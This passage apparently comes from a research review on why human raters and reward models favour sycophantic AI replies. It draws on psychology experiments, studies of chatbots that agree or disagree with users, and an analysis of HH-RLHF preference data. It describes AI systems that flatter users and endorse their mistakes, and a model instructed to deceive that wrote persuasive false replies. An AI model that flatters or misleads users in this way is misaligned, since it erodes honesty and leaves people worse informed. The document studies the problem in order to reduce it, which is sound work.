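The set-up also made agreement unusually easy to notice. Only people who could reliably tell which sources shared their politics reached the final stage (97 of 154 in the first run and 101 of 186 in the second). Each source kept the same photograph throughout, so participants could form an impression of it over 40 answers. A rater comparing two unsigned replies has no similar cue to link an impression to.

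Participants also rated the sources' skill, not the quality of any single answer. They came closest to judging an answer when deciding whether to change their minds, and the same "yes" or "no" influenced them more if it came from a political ally. A reply to the man with the oak is longer than one word and usually gives reasons, so a rater can judge both the reasons and their author.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

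People tend to find reasons more convincing when they already accept the conclusion, an effect called biased assimilation. In the best-known demonstration, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so a better method could not explain any preference students showed for their own side's study.

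Students read about each study's method and some criticisms of it, then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, at −2.1 and −0.3, but gave the higher rating to the one that agreed with them. The gap between the two ratings was 3.1 points for supporters and 1.8 for opponents, and ratings of how convincing the studies were showed much the same pattern. When other researchers repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, the gaps in the quality ratings were 3.2 and 2.8.

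Lord and colleagues' second and more famous conclusion, that reading mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, has held up less well than their first. They relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed and had no comparison group that read different evidence. Later experimenters who randomly varied the evidence found that supporters and opponents both shifted their views toward the evidence they read.

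For preference data, the ratings matter more than the change of mind, because the reward model is trained only on which reply the rater picks. A person can learn something from a study and still give it a low mark. Similarly, a rater might finish the correcting reply less sure that lightning never strikes twice, but still pick the two-metre reply as better written.

Agreement also affects experts' judgements of research. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) recounts that in 1993 J. J. Koehler sent a description of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organizations. It was a common type of experiment, in which a "sender" tries to transmit an image to a "receiver" elsewhere. Koehler varied whether it had found telepathy and whether the researchers had done it well, for instance in how they randomized the images and kept the two people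 apart. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Both groups rated the experiment more favourably when its result matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

With response rates that low, the people who replied may have been those with the strongest feelings on the subject. Their written comments also showed bias less clearly than their ratings did. Most comments were negative whatever the quality of the study, and the sceptics criticized the good version less than the bad one, even though their ratings were more biased. Still, an AI company can't assume that hiring raters who know the subject will prevent biased assimilation.

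These participants had strong views or had devoted part of their lives to a question, whereas few raters care much about lightning. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people how they expected a study to turn out before showing them the research report. Those whose expectation proved correct rated the study's methods more highly and its results as more important and interesting. This suggests that people can favour research that matches their expectations even when they have no cause to defend. Other experiments used material more like an assistant's reply than a research report is. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation when people judged essays on two controversial issues, and Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found it when people judged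 arguments about affirmative action and gun control.

Much of the effect seems to come from how people read what they disagree with. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge likewise found that participants disputed opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically.

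That fits the oak prompt well. The two-metre reply is based on the myth, so a rater who believes the myth has no reason to question it. The correcting reply contradicts what the rater believes, so the rater looks for flaws in it. Almost any reply has some, such as a missing source, an overconfident sentence or an unmentioned exception. The rater then has honest, specific reasons for preferring the two-metre reply, and would probably be surprised to learn that the myth had influenced the choice.

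Biased assimilation does not require the rater to like anyone. The students in the capital punishment experiment had no relationship with the invented researchers, and the essays and arguments could have had their effect as text alone. Biased assimilation is therefore the simpler explanation for anonymous text. It also avoids the main difficulty with applying similarity-attraction to AI replies, because a rater who believes that one assistant wrote both replies still has two arguments to judge.

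A halo effect and biased assimilation can operate together, since a reader who finds an argument weak may also think less of whoever wrote it. But they should affect ratings of unrelated content differently. Suppose the man with the oak also asks how to keep his phone dry, and both replies give him identical advice about the phone. A halo effect should make that advice seem better when it comes with agreement about lightning, just as shared politics made sources seem better at the shape task. Biased assimilation should affect only the rater's judgement of the passage on lightning. Having raters score the two parts separately would help show which process was at work.

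### When agreement is evidence of competence

A rater who favours agreement may be acting rationally, although this has looked irrational so far. If I have good reason to think I am right about something, then a person who agrees with me is probably right about it too, which is some evidence that they know the subject.

A little probability shows how far the argument goes. Say that a rater is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and that people who are this sure do turn out to be right 80% of the time. A source is either an expert, who gives the correct answer 90% of the time, or a guesser, who gives it half the time. The rater begins by thinking these equally likely. An expert will agree with the rater if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

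0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

while a guesser will agree half the time. If the source agrees, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. A rater who had no idea of the answer would learn nothing about the source either way.

Similar reasoning can justify judging an unwelcome argument harshly. If a bathroom scale shows that a grown man weighs 20 kilograms, he should suspect the scale. Likewise, a sceptic with good grounds for thinking telepathy impossible may reasonably suspect an undetected flaw in an experiment that finds it. Two people can even draw opposite conclusions from the same facts while both update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. *Polarization and disagreement* gives the example of a handwriting sample in a criminal case. Alice thinks cramped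 writing is more typical of suspect A, while Bob thinks it more typical of suspect B, so a cramped sample makes Alice surer of A's guilt and Bob less sure.

This defence covers only some of the behaviour in these experiments. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Boorman and co-workers, in which people judged financial assets and watched others do the same. Before learning an asset's true value, participants gave more credit to those who agreed with them, which is reasonable for anyone who trusts their own judgement. But after learning the true value, they gave considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with and hardly any for correct judgements they had disagreed with. By then they knew the other person had been right, so agreement should not have affected the credit they gave.

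Participants' judgements in the shape task are also hard to defend. They gave political agreement about twice the weight of a 30-point difference in accuracy, even after watching each source classify 20 shapes. If sound political views are a sign of general intelligence, which might help with shapes, that could justify a small advantage for the like-minded source before participants had seen any shapes. It can't easily justify so large an advantage afterwards.

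Even a perfectly rational rater can produce sycophantic training data. A rater who is rightly 80% sure of each belief will be wrong about one in five, and if agreement decides those comparisons, the reward model learns that the false reply was better. But rationality changes the likely remedy. A rational rater who sees solid evidence that lightning often strikes the same place twice should stop preferring the two-metre reply, because that preference depended entirely on the mistaken belief. If the rater prefers the reply out of warmth towards its source, evidence about lightning may be less effective.

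### Flattery for the target and for the bystander

An agreeable reply could also earn a better rating through flattery. Psychologists study flattery as a form of ingratiation, which Vonk, in *Ingratiation*, defines as behaviour intended to make someone like you. Another form is opinion conformity, which means voicing someone's opinions so that they will like you. The definition depends on the motive, so a sentence that is opinion conformity from a job applicant can be plain agreement from a friend.

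Opinion conformity works by exploiting similarity-attraction, so the two aren't fully rival explanations. An ingratiator who echoes the boss's politics expects the boss to like people who share them. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, notes that ingratiators avoid suspicion by agreeing on important matters and disagreeing on minor ones. A reply that corrected the man about the usual height of an oak but accepted his belief about lightning might therefore please him more than one that agreed with everything he said. If raters rewarded this mixture, training could produce it without anyone designing it.

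Compliments are a rival explanation, since they can win approval without any shared opinion. People enjoy praise and find it hard to dislike someone who thinks well of them.

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. This is the clearest sign that liking only partly carries over into ratings of quality. Applying Byrne's large effects on liking unchanged to the question "which reply is better?" would therefore predict too large an effect. Gordon's results also depended on the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the research took place in a laboratory. A later meta-analysis by Higgins and co-workers found a correlation between ingratiation and ratings of .33 in the laboratory and .21 in the field.

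Gordon's results also depended on whether the person judging was the target of the ingratiation or a bystander. According to Vonk, bystanders notice ingratiation quickly, especially when someone with little power flatters someone with more, because they can see what the flatterer stands to gain. Targets are less suspicious because they want to believe the compliment. The psychologist Edward Jones, who wrote the first major book on the subject in 1964, called this an "autistic conspiracy", in which both people get what they want and neither wants to examine the exchange closely.

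Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, add that flattery usually agrees with the target's favourable self-image, so the target sees nothing odd about it. Across experiments with 4,612 participants, they found that observers were unimpressed by flattery and thought less of leaders who rewarded it. Observers often decided that such a leader had naively fallen for the compliments, and so judged the leader less competent.

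Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that bystanders can respond coolly even to a compliment that seems sincere. A bystander may consciously approve of the compliment but spontaneously compare themselves with the person who received it, which makes their reaction less favourable.

This difference between targets and bystanders corresponds to the two ways of collecting preference data. Under author-coupled labelling, the rater wrote the prompt and is therefore the target of any praise in the reply. If the man with the oak rates a reply that calls him a careful planner, the compliment should raise the rating. Under independent labelling, the rater watches an assistant compliment somebody else, so the compliment should raise the rating less and may even lower it. If self-agreement explains the ratings, however, an outside rater who believes the myth should favour the two-metre reply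 whether or not it flatters the man.

An advertising experiment suggests that people may respond to flattery even when it is impersonal and its motive is obvious. Medical Economics reports that researchers showed 55 students an overly flattering piece of direct mail from a shop. The students rated the shop more highly, both when they had little time to think and when they were asked again a few days later, though the researchers had expected them to discount the compliments. The effect was stronger in students who had been criticizing themselves. The mail was not written for these students in particular, so flattery may not need the personal relationship that similarity-attraction seems to require. But a favourable view of a shop is closer to liking than to a judgement of someone's work.

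It is less certain that bystanders would be suspicious of a flattering AI reply. *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* reports that people rated friendly behaviour more moderately when it was directed at a superior, because they thought it might be ingratiation. An AI assistant has no obvious boss to impress or promotion to win, so an outside rater might take its praise as good manners. But a rater who thinks of it as a company's product, with customers to keep, might be as cynical as someone watching a colleague praise the boss.

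## Experiments in which people rate AI systems that agree or disagree with them

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford began testing whether people prefer computers that resemble them. Clifford Nass and his colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used a few simple cues to make computers seem dominant or submissive, and tested them on 48 people. They concluded that people respond to a computer with a given personality much as they would to a person with that personality.

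A later experiment is closer to the task of rating replies. Nass and Lee (2000), in *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?*, had people listen to five book reviews on a shopping website, read by a synthetic voice that sounded either extroverted or introverted. Everyone heard the same words. Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, report that people whose personality matched the voice had a higher opinion of the voice, the reviewer and the reviews. The sound of a voice has no bearing on whether a book review is good, so this is the kind of halo effect that would have to occur if attraction to similar opinions explains why raters reward sycophancy.

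People don't always prefer a machine whose personality matches theirs, though. *Can Robots Manifest Personality?* describes an experiment in which 48 people enjoyed AIBO, Sony's robot dog, more when its personality was the opposite of their own. These machines had personalities but no opinions. Language models have since made it easy to vary the opinions a machine expresses.

### Arguing for or against the user's opinion

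In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) came close to repeating Byrne's experiments with an AI system as the stranger. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and gave each person one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, research on animals, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Participants first rated their agreement with four statements about the topic, which placed them on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour). They then discussed the topic with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes.

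In this two-by-two experiment, the model had hidden instructions to argue either for or against the motion, and to behave as either an extrovert or an introvert. Each participant got one of the four combinations at random. Supporters and opponents of space exploration therefore got models with the same four sets of instructions, so better arguments on one side can't explain why the two groups rated that side differently.

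After the chat, participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including competence (whether it was intelligent, capable and effective). The more strongly participants favoured the motion, the more competent they found the model that argued for it (.23) and the less competent they found the model that argued against it (−.20). For trust, the figures were .29 and −.24.

These figures match the slopes in the paper's regression table, so they are better read as the change in a rating, in points, for each one-point change in opinion, although Eder and colleagues call them correlations. The standardized effects, which are closer to correlations, are a little smaller, at .19 for competence and .22 for trust. The last column of the table below uses the slopes to work out how much higher people rated a model that agreed with them than one that disagreed, if their own opinion was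 one point from neutral.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Slope, model arguing for | Slope, model arguing against | Advantage of the agreeing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | .23 | −.20 | 0.43 |
| Trust | .29 | −.24 | 0.53 |
| Satisfaction | .22 | −.14 | 0.36 |
| Persuasiveness | .27 | −.25 | 0.52 |

These effects are modest. The match between the participant's opinion and the model's explained less than 5% of the variation in any of the four ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve and two participants are each one point from neutral, there is about a 62% chance that the one who meets an agreeing model will give a higher competence rating than the one who meets a disagreeing model. In the meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, the equivalent figure for liking between people was 77%.

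Participants also found the agreeing models warmer and more like themselves. So far the results match what similarity-attraction predicts, and agreement also improved people's opinion of the models' ability.

Matching personalities had no such benefit. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted model about equally, but introverts found the introverted model less competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with a partner that didn't help. Some participants may also never have noticed the model's personality. The researchers checked it by having GPT-5 classify test conversations, and 47 of 50 classifications were correct, but a model instructed to detect introversion may do so better than a person focused on a discussion about taxes.

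If people liked sources just for resembling them, a match in personality should have helped as well as a match in opinion. The result fits better with explanations in which people respond to agreement itself. One is Byrne's idea that agreement reassures people they are right, since sharing someone's introversion is no evidence that their view on hate speech laws is correct. Another is biased assimilation, which concerns arguments rather than personality. The experiment can't distinguish between these two.

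Participants thought the agreeing model was more persuasive, but the disagreeing model changed their opinions more. In the regression results, people who started one point from neutral moved about 0.35 points towards a model that disagreed with them, but only about 0.05 points further in their original direction when the model agreed. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one the next time. But this effect can't explain all of the movement, because people who started neutral also shifted by about 0.2 points towards whichever side the model took.

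People are therefore poor judges of which arguments have persuaded them, and a reward model would learn only from their judgements.

The agreeing and disagreeing models differed in more than their opinions. In one sample conversation from Eder and colleagues, the agreeing model opens its turns with phrases such as "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!" and then builds on what the user wrote. In another, the disagreeing model concedes that the user has a point but raises one objection after another. The first model was also playing an extrovert and the second an introvert, which exaggerates the contrast. Participants may have been rewarding the encouragement or an easier conversation. Ruling this out would have required an agreeing model that offered no encouragement, or a disagreeing one that offered just as much.

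### Advice that takes the user's side

Whether to favour space exploration is a matter of opinion, so the agreeing model in that experiment wasn't necessarily sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose cases in which most people would say the user had behaved badly. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans in total.

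In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each dispute, the forum's members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Some participants read a reply that endorsed their character's behaviour, while others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't.

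Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model's ability 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to consult it again. After receiving sycophantic replies, participants were more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize.

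These results are closer to sycophancy than those of Eder and colleagues, but further from similarity-attraction. Telling people that they behaved well in a quarrel is partly a compliment, so flattery explains the higher ratings at least as easily as shared opinions do. Participants in the first two experiments may not even have shared the AI's opinion, because someone can play a character in a dispute while privately agreeing with the forum. Yet quality ratings rose more in those experiments (0.64 and 0.90 points) than among people discussing their own conflicts (0.46 points). This is weak evidence that some participants sided with the character they were playing, whatever they thought themselves. The comparison can't settle much, because one short reply to an invented dispute is very different from a long chat about a real one.

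Cheng and colleagues made two further changes that bear directly on whether people need to like the source.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies and the wording was the same. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and their trust in the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher. But the label did not significantly affect how far a sycophantic reply convinced participants that they were in the right.

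The first experiment also varied the style of the replies. Half sounded warm and human, with informal language and signs of emotion, and half sounded neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to quality ratings, trust in the adviser's ability or the intention to return. The only exception was that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by less when the reply was warm, and this difference only just reached statistical significance.

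If people rate agreeing replies highly because they have come to like the author, then a human label and a friendly style should also raise quality ratings, since both make an author easier to like. Agreement should probably also count for more when participants believe the author is a person. The human label did raise ratings, but so did agreement in the experiments where all participants knew they were dealing with an AI. The friendly style, which should have been the most direct way to increase liking, had no detectable effect on quality ratings.

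This counts against an explanation based on liking but doesn't rule it out. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants how much they liked the adviser, so the friendly replies may not have made anyone like it more. People may also respond to an AI as though it were a person, as Nass believed, in which case we wouldn't expect the label to change much. And each experiment had only about 200 people in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference in the effect of agreement. The results do make it unlikely that agreement works only through the hope of being liked back.

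Participants' own descriptions, however, fit biased assimilation better than attraction to similar opinions. They often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the replies were also more persuasive to people who thought the adviser was objective. People who use these words seem to believe the reply is correct, as biased assimilation predicts. Someone who merely liked the adviser would have less reason to call it objective.

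### Comparisons with a neutral assistant

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. They tried writing neutral replies but dropped them because readers often took them as implicit approval. The higher ratings for sycophantic replies could therefore be a reward for agreeing, a penalty for disagreeing, or both, though Rosenbaum would have attributed them entirely to the penalty.

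In a smaller experiment that included a neutral chatbot, people trusted a chatbot that agreed with them no more than the neutral one. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 people to discuss whether economic growth can help protect the environment. One chatbot always agreed with the participant, one always disagreed, and a balanced one gave an argument on each side. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the disagreeing one. Participants trusted the balanced and agreeing chatbots significantly more than the disagreeing one, but the difference between the balanced and agreeing chatbots was not significant.

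Rosenbaum would have expected this pattern, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Participants rated trust partly by how objective the advice seemed, which favors a chatbot that presents both sides. The disagreeing chatbot also had to oppose whatever participants wrote, so it switched sides when they adopted its view, and one participant called it unreliable for that reason. Someone who distrusts a chatbot for contradicting itself doesn't necessarily dislike its opinions. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models, and tested a single topic that few people feel strongly about.

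Like Eder and colleagues, Song and colleagues found that the least trusted chatbot changed the most minds. After talking to it, 59% of participants changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot. But 33% changed their position even after talking to the chatbot that agreed with everything they said. The researchers counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, so many of these participants may only have become less sure of their original position.

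In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and disagree gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth version had no such instructions and served as a baseline for the assistant's ordinary behaviour. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

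Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage.

The baseline wasn't neutral, however. On a standard test of agreement with users' stated views, it agreed 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions. The objective version's accuracy was 82%, the baseline's was 60% and the strongly sycophantic version's was 9%. The baseline earned about the same ratings as the strongly sycophantic version, even though it gave in far less often.

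This suggests that, past some point, agreeing more doesn't win an assistant more approval. Raters who react this way would penalize an assistant for disagreeing often, but give it little extra reward for always agreeing. If they also judge the tone of the disagreement, developers might be able to reduce the penalty without making the assistant less accurate. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether the objective version lost approval because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed, since its instructions changed both.

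The results may be different for personal problems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people describe a situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it with an AI that either affirmed their views or stayed impartial. Both versions had the same instructions about tone, format and conversational style. Participants felt that the affirming AI gave them more emotional support than the impartial one (by 0.54 standard deviations) and boosted their self-esteem more (by 0.73). Here agreement, or at least affirmation, appealed to people in a way that the absence of criticism alone can't explain.

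But participants rated the two versions about equally for informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, not significant). A strong halo effect would have raised their ratings of the affirming AI's advice too. Participants apparently enjoyed the affirmation and kept it separate from their judgement of the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI every other day, while the rest talked to none. Participants found conversations with the affirming AI more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one. "Helpful" can cover both comfort and information, and someone who has just felt understood may reasonably call a conversation helpful because it was comforting. Anthropic also used the word when it asked crowdworkers to choose between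 replies. Developers might collect less sycophantic data from the same people if they asked separately how useful the information was.

### When the source has a political side

In the experiments so far, the systems that agreed with users and the systems that disagreed also gave different arguments. Two studies of political trust come closer to varying only what people think of the source.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same language model. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and reflected left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both cited independent fact-checkers where possible, so they usually reached the same verdict on a headline. Each was correct on at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones.

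In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one.

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. A like-minded chatbot raised trust in true headlines slightly more, a difference He and colleagues call negligible, and was no better at lowering trust in false ones. Participants mostly recognized which way each chatbot leaned, so the weak effect wasn't simply due to their missing its politics.

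This result gives little support to an explanation based on attraction. People accepted much the same answers about equally, whether they came from a like-minded source or an opposing one. Shared politics mattered more in the shape experiment by Marks and colleagues, perhaps because the sources there gave no reasons for their answers. The fact-checkers in the experiment by He and colleagues explained their answers and cited sources, as AI assistants often do, so that experiment may be a better guide to how people would rate an assistant's replies. But it asked participants how much they trusted the headline, not how good the chatbot's answer was.

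Participants showed much clearer preferences when they could pick their own fact-checker. In the second experiment, with 293 people, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both groups favoured their own side, as people did when choosing whom to consult about shapes. But 75.4% of moderates also picked the left-leaning chatbot, which similarity can't easily explain. Participants saw each chatbot described by the outlets it used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, so many may have chosen the outlets they thought more accurate. They also chose before reading any answers, so their choices show which chatbot they wanted to hear from but not how they would have judged the replies.

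In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed people's beliefs about ChatGPT without changing its instructions. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

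This warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by 28% and their ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. Telling people about bias in no particular direction, which AI companies were trying to correct, did not have the same effect. Participants therefore seem to have reacted to whose side ChatGPT was on, not just to hearing that it might be biased.

So people can judge a source's arguments more harshly because they think it belongs to the other side. But the study didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so it shows a dislike of opponents without testing attraction to allies. The arguments also varied somewhat, because ChatGPT responded to what participants wrote, and those who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

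The fact-checking study seems to contradict this one, but the tasks were different. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people to give up an opinion they already held, while many of the headlines that He and colleagues used probably meant little to the people who rated them. A source's politics may matter most when the source tells people something they would rather not believe. He and colleagues found one such case. Participants gained less trust in a true but politically uncongenial headline if the chatbot that confirmed it also seemed politically distant.

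### From a rating to a choice

Most participants in these experiments met one system and gave it a mark. It isn't obvious how such marks would translate into preference comparisons.

Agreement could have a larger effect when people choose between two replies than when each person rates only one system. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 for competence may be another's 3. This adds a lot of noise when researchers compare ratings from people who saw different systems, as Eder and colleagues did. The noise disappears when the same person judges both replies, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. An agreeing reply with an average advantage of 0.43 points could therefore win more than 62% of direct comparisons.

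Seeing both replies could also have the opposite effect. Participants who read a sycophantic reply in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues never saw the critical one, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who reads both replies to the oak prompt learns from one that lightning can strike the same place twice, and may then notice that the other could get a man killed. Eder and colleagues found that people learn from a model that disagrees with them but rate it lower, so seeing both replies doesn't guarantee that raters will prefer the better one.

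The last of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest here to a direct comparison. Five hundred people had short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels, and then said which one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice.

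Ibrahim and colleagues asked people which AI they wanted to interact with, which is a better measure of liking than of quality. If they had asked which AI gave the best advice, the affirming AI's lead might have been smaller, because an earlier group of participants had found its information no more useful than the neutral AI's.

These participants were also discussing their own lives, as raters may do under author-coupled labelling. A rater has much less reason to feel understood by either reply under independent labelling.

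## What existing preference data show

The people in these experiments rated AI systems for research, not for training. Developers have also published large collections of preference comparisons, some of which were used in training, and researchers have searched them for signs that people choose replies that agree with the user. The best-studied collection is HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"), which contains the choices Bai and colleagues gathered from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

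### Replies that match the user's beliefs

The claim that human preference data favor sycophancy comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues. They examined 15,000 random pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to learn what distinguished the replies crowdworkers chose from the ones they rejected.

They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 24 qualities, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or better written. It could also call the pair equal. Each comparison became a number φ, which was 1 if reply A had more of the quality, −1 if reply B had more, and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

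P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but with the difference between the two scores calculated from named qualities. Each α is a weight, estimated from the crowdworkers' choices, for how much one quality counts when all the others are equal. The regression correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons. A large reward model trained on the same data was correct about 72% of the time, so the list of qualities seems to cover most of what such a model could learn from these choices.

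Matching the user's beliefs had the largest weight, about 0.24. If two replies were otherwise equal, raters would prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs about 56% of the time instead of 50%. An authoritative tone, empathy and relevance came next, followed by truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out, and again with individual qualities left out, matching the user's beliefs always stayed near the top, though an authoritative tone sometimes overtook it. They also assumed at the outset that most qualities have almost no effect, which pulls the estimates towards zero, so the true effect of matching beliefs may be slightly larger.

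GPT-4's matches included much more than agreement with an opinion. The researchers asked it which reply agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied, and combined the results for stated and implied views. Matching a user's preferences is often ordinary helpfulness. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, a lentil curry matches her preferences better than a beef stew, and any sensible rater would choose it. Some of the six points must come from cases like this, which have nothing to do with sycophancy.

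The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. It controls for truthfulness, which should separate a preference for correct replies from a preference for agreement, but only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which reply was more truthful. If the user was right and only one reply agreed, but GPT-4 rated both equally truthful, a crowdworker who picked the correct reply would have increased the weight for agreement.

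### Corrections judged by outsiders

The regression gives agreement more weight than truthfulness. Taken literally, it predicts that raters would slightly prefer the two-metre reply about the oak to the correction if the replies differed only in those two features. But crowdworkers usually preferred the correction when Sharma and colleagues gave them pairs of this kind.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from an existing test of popular falsehoods and a podcast on diet myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked those suggestions. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. Each prompt has two replies, one arguing persuasively that the user is right and the other explaining why the user is wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They received almost no instructions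 except to choose the better reply without looking anything up.

The crowdworkers chose the correction less reliably on harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, as a proxy for how likely a person would be to believe it. The easiest group includes the claim that celery juice can cure autoimmune disorders, and the hardest includes the claim that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. This proxy is very rough, because Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true.

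For each misconception, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 false replies, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so a crowdworker who chose the false reply may have been responding to better writing.

These crowdworkers judged replies to prompts they had not written. If they strongly tended to side with the user, they should have chosen many of the false replies on easy items too. They mostly didn't, which suggests that outsiders rarely back a user who is plainly wrong.

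Self-agreement could explain the harder items, since more crowdworkers probably believe the myth about sleepwalkers than the one about celery juice. But a crowdworker who knows nothing about sleepwalking, and can't look it up, has to go by which reply sounds more convincing. The researchers didn't ask the crowdworkers what they believed, so the test can't show whether they shared the mistake or just didn't know the answer.

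The quality of the correction also mattered, at least for the reward model used in training Claude 2. It scored the false reply above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction that gave reasons above the false reply. Even on the hardest misconceptions, the false reply scored higher than a reasoned correction only 45% of the time.

### Whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong

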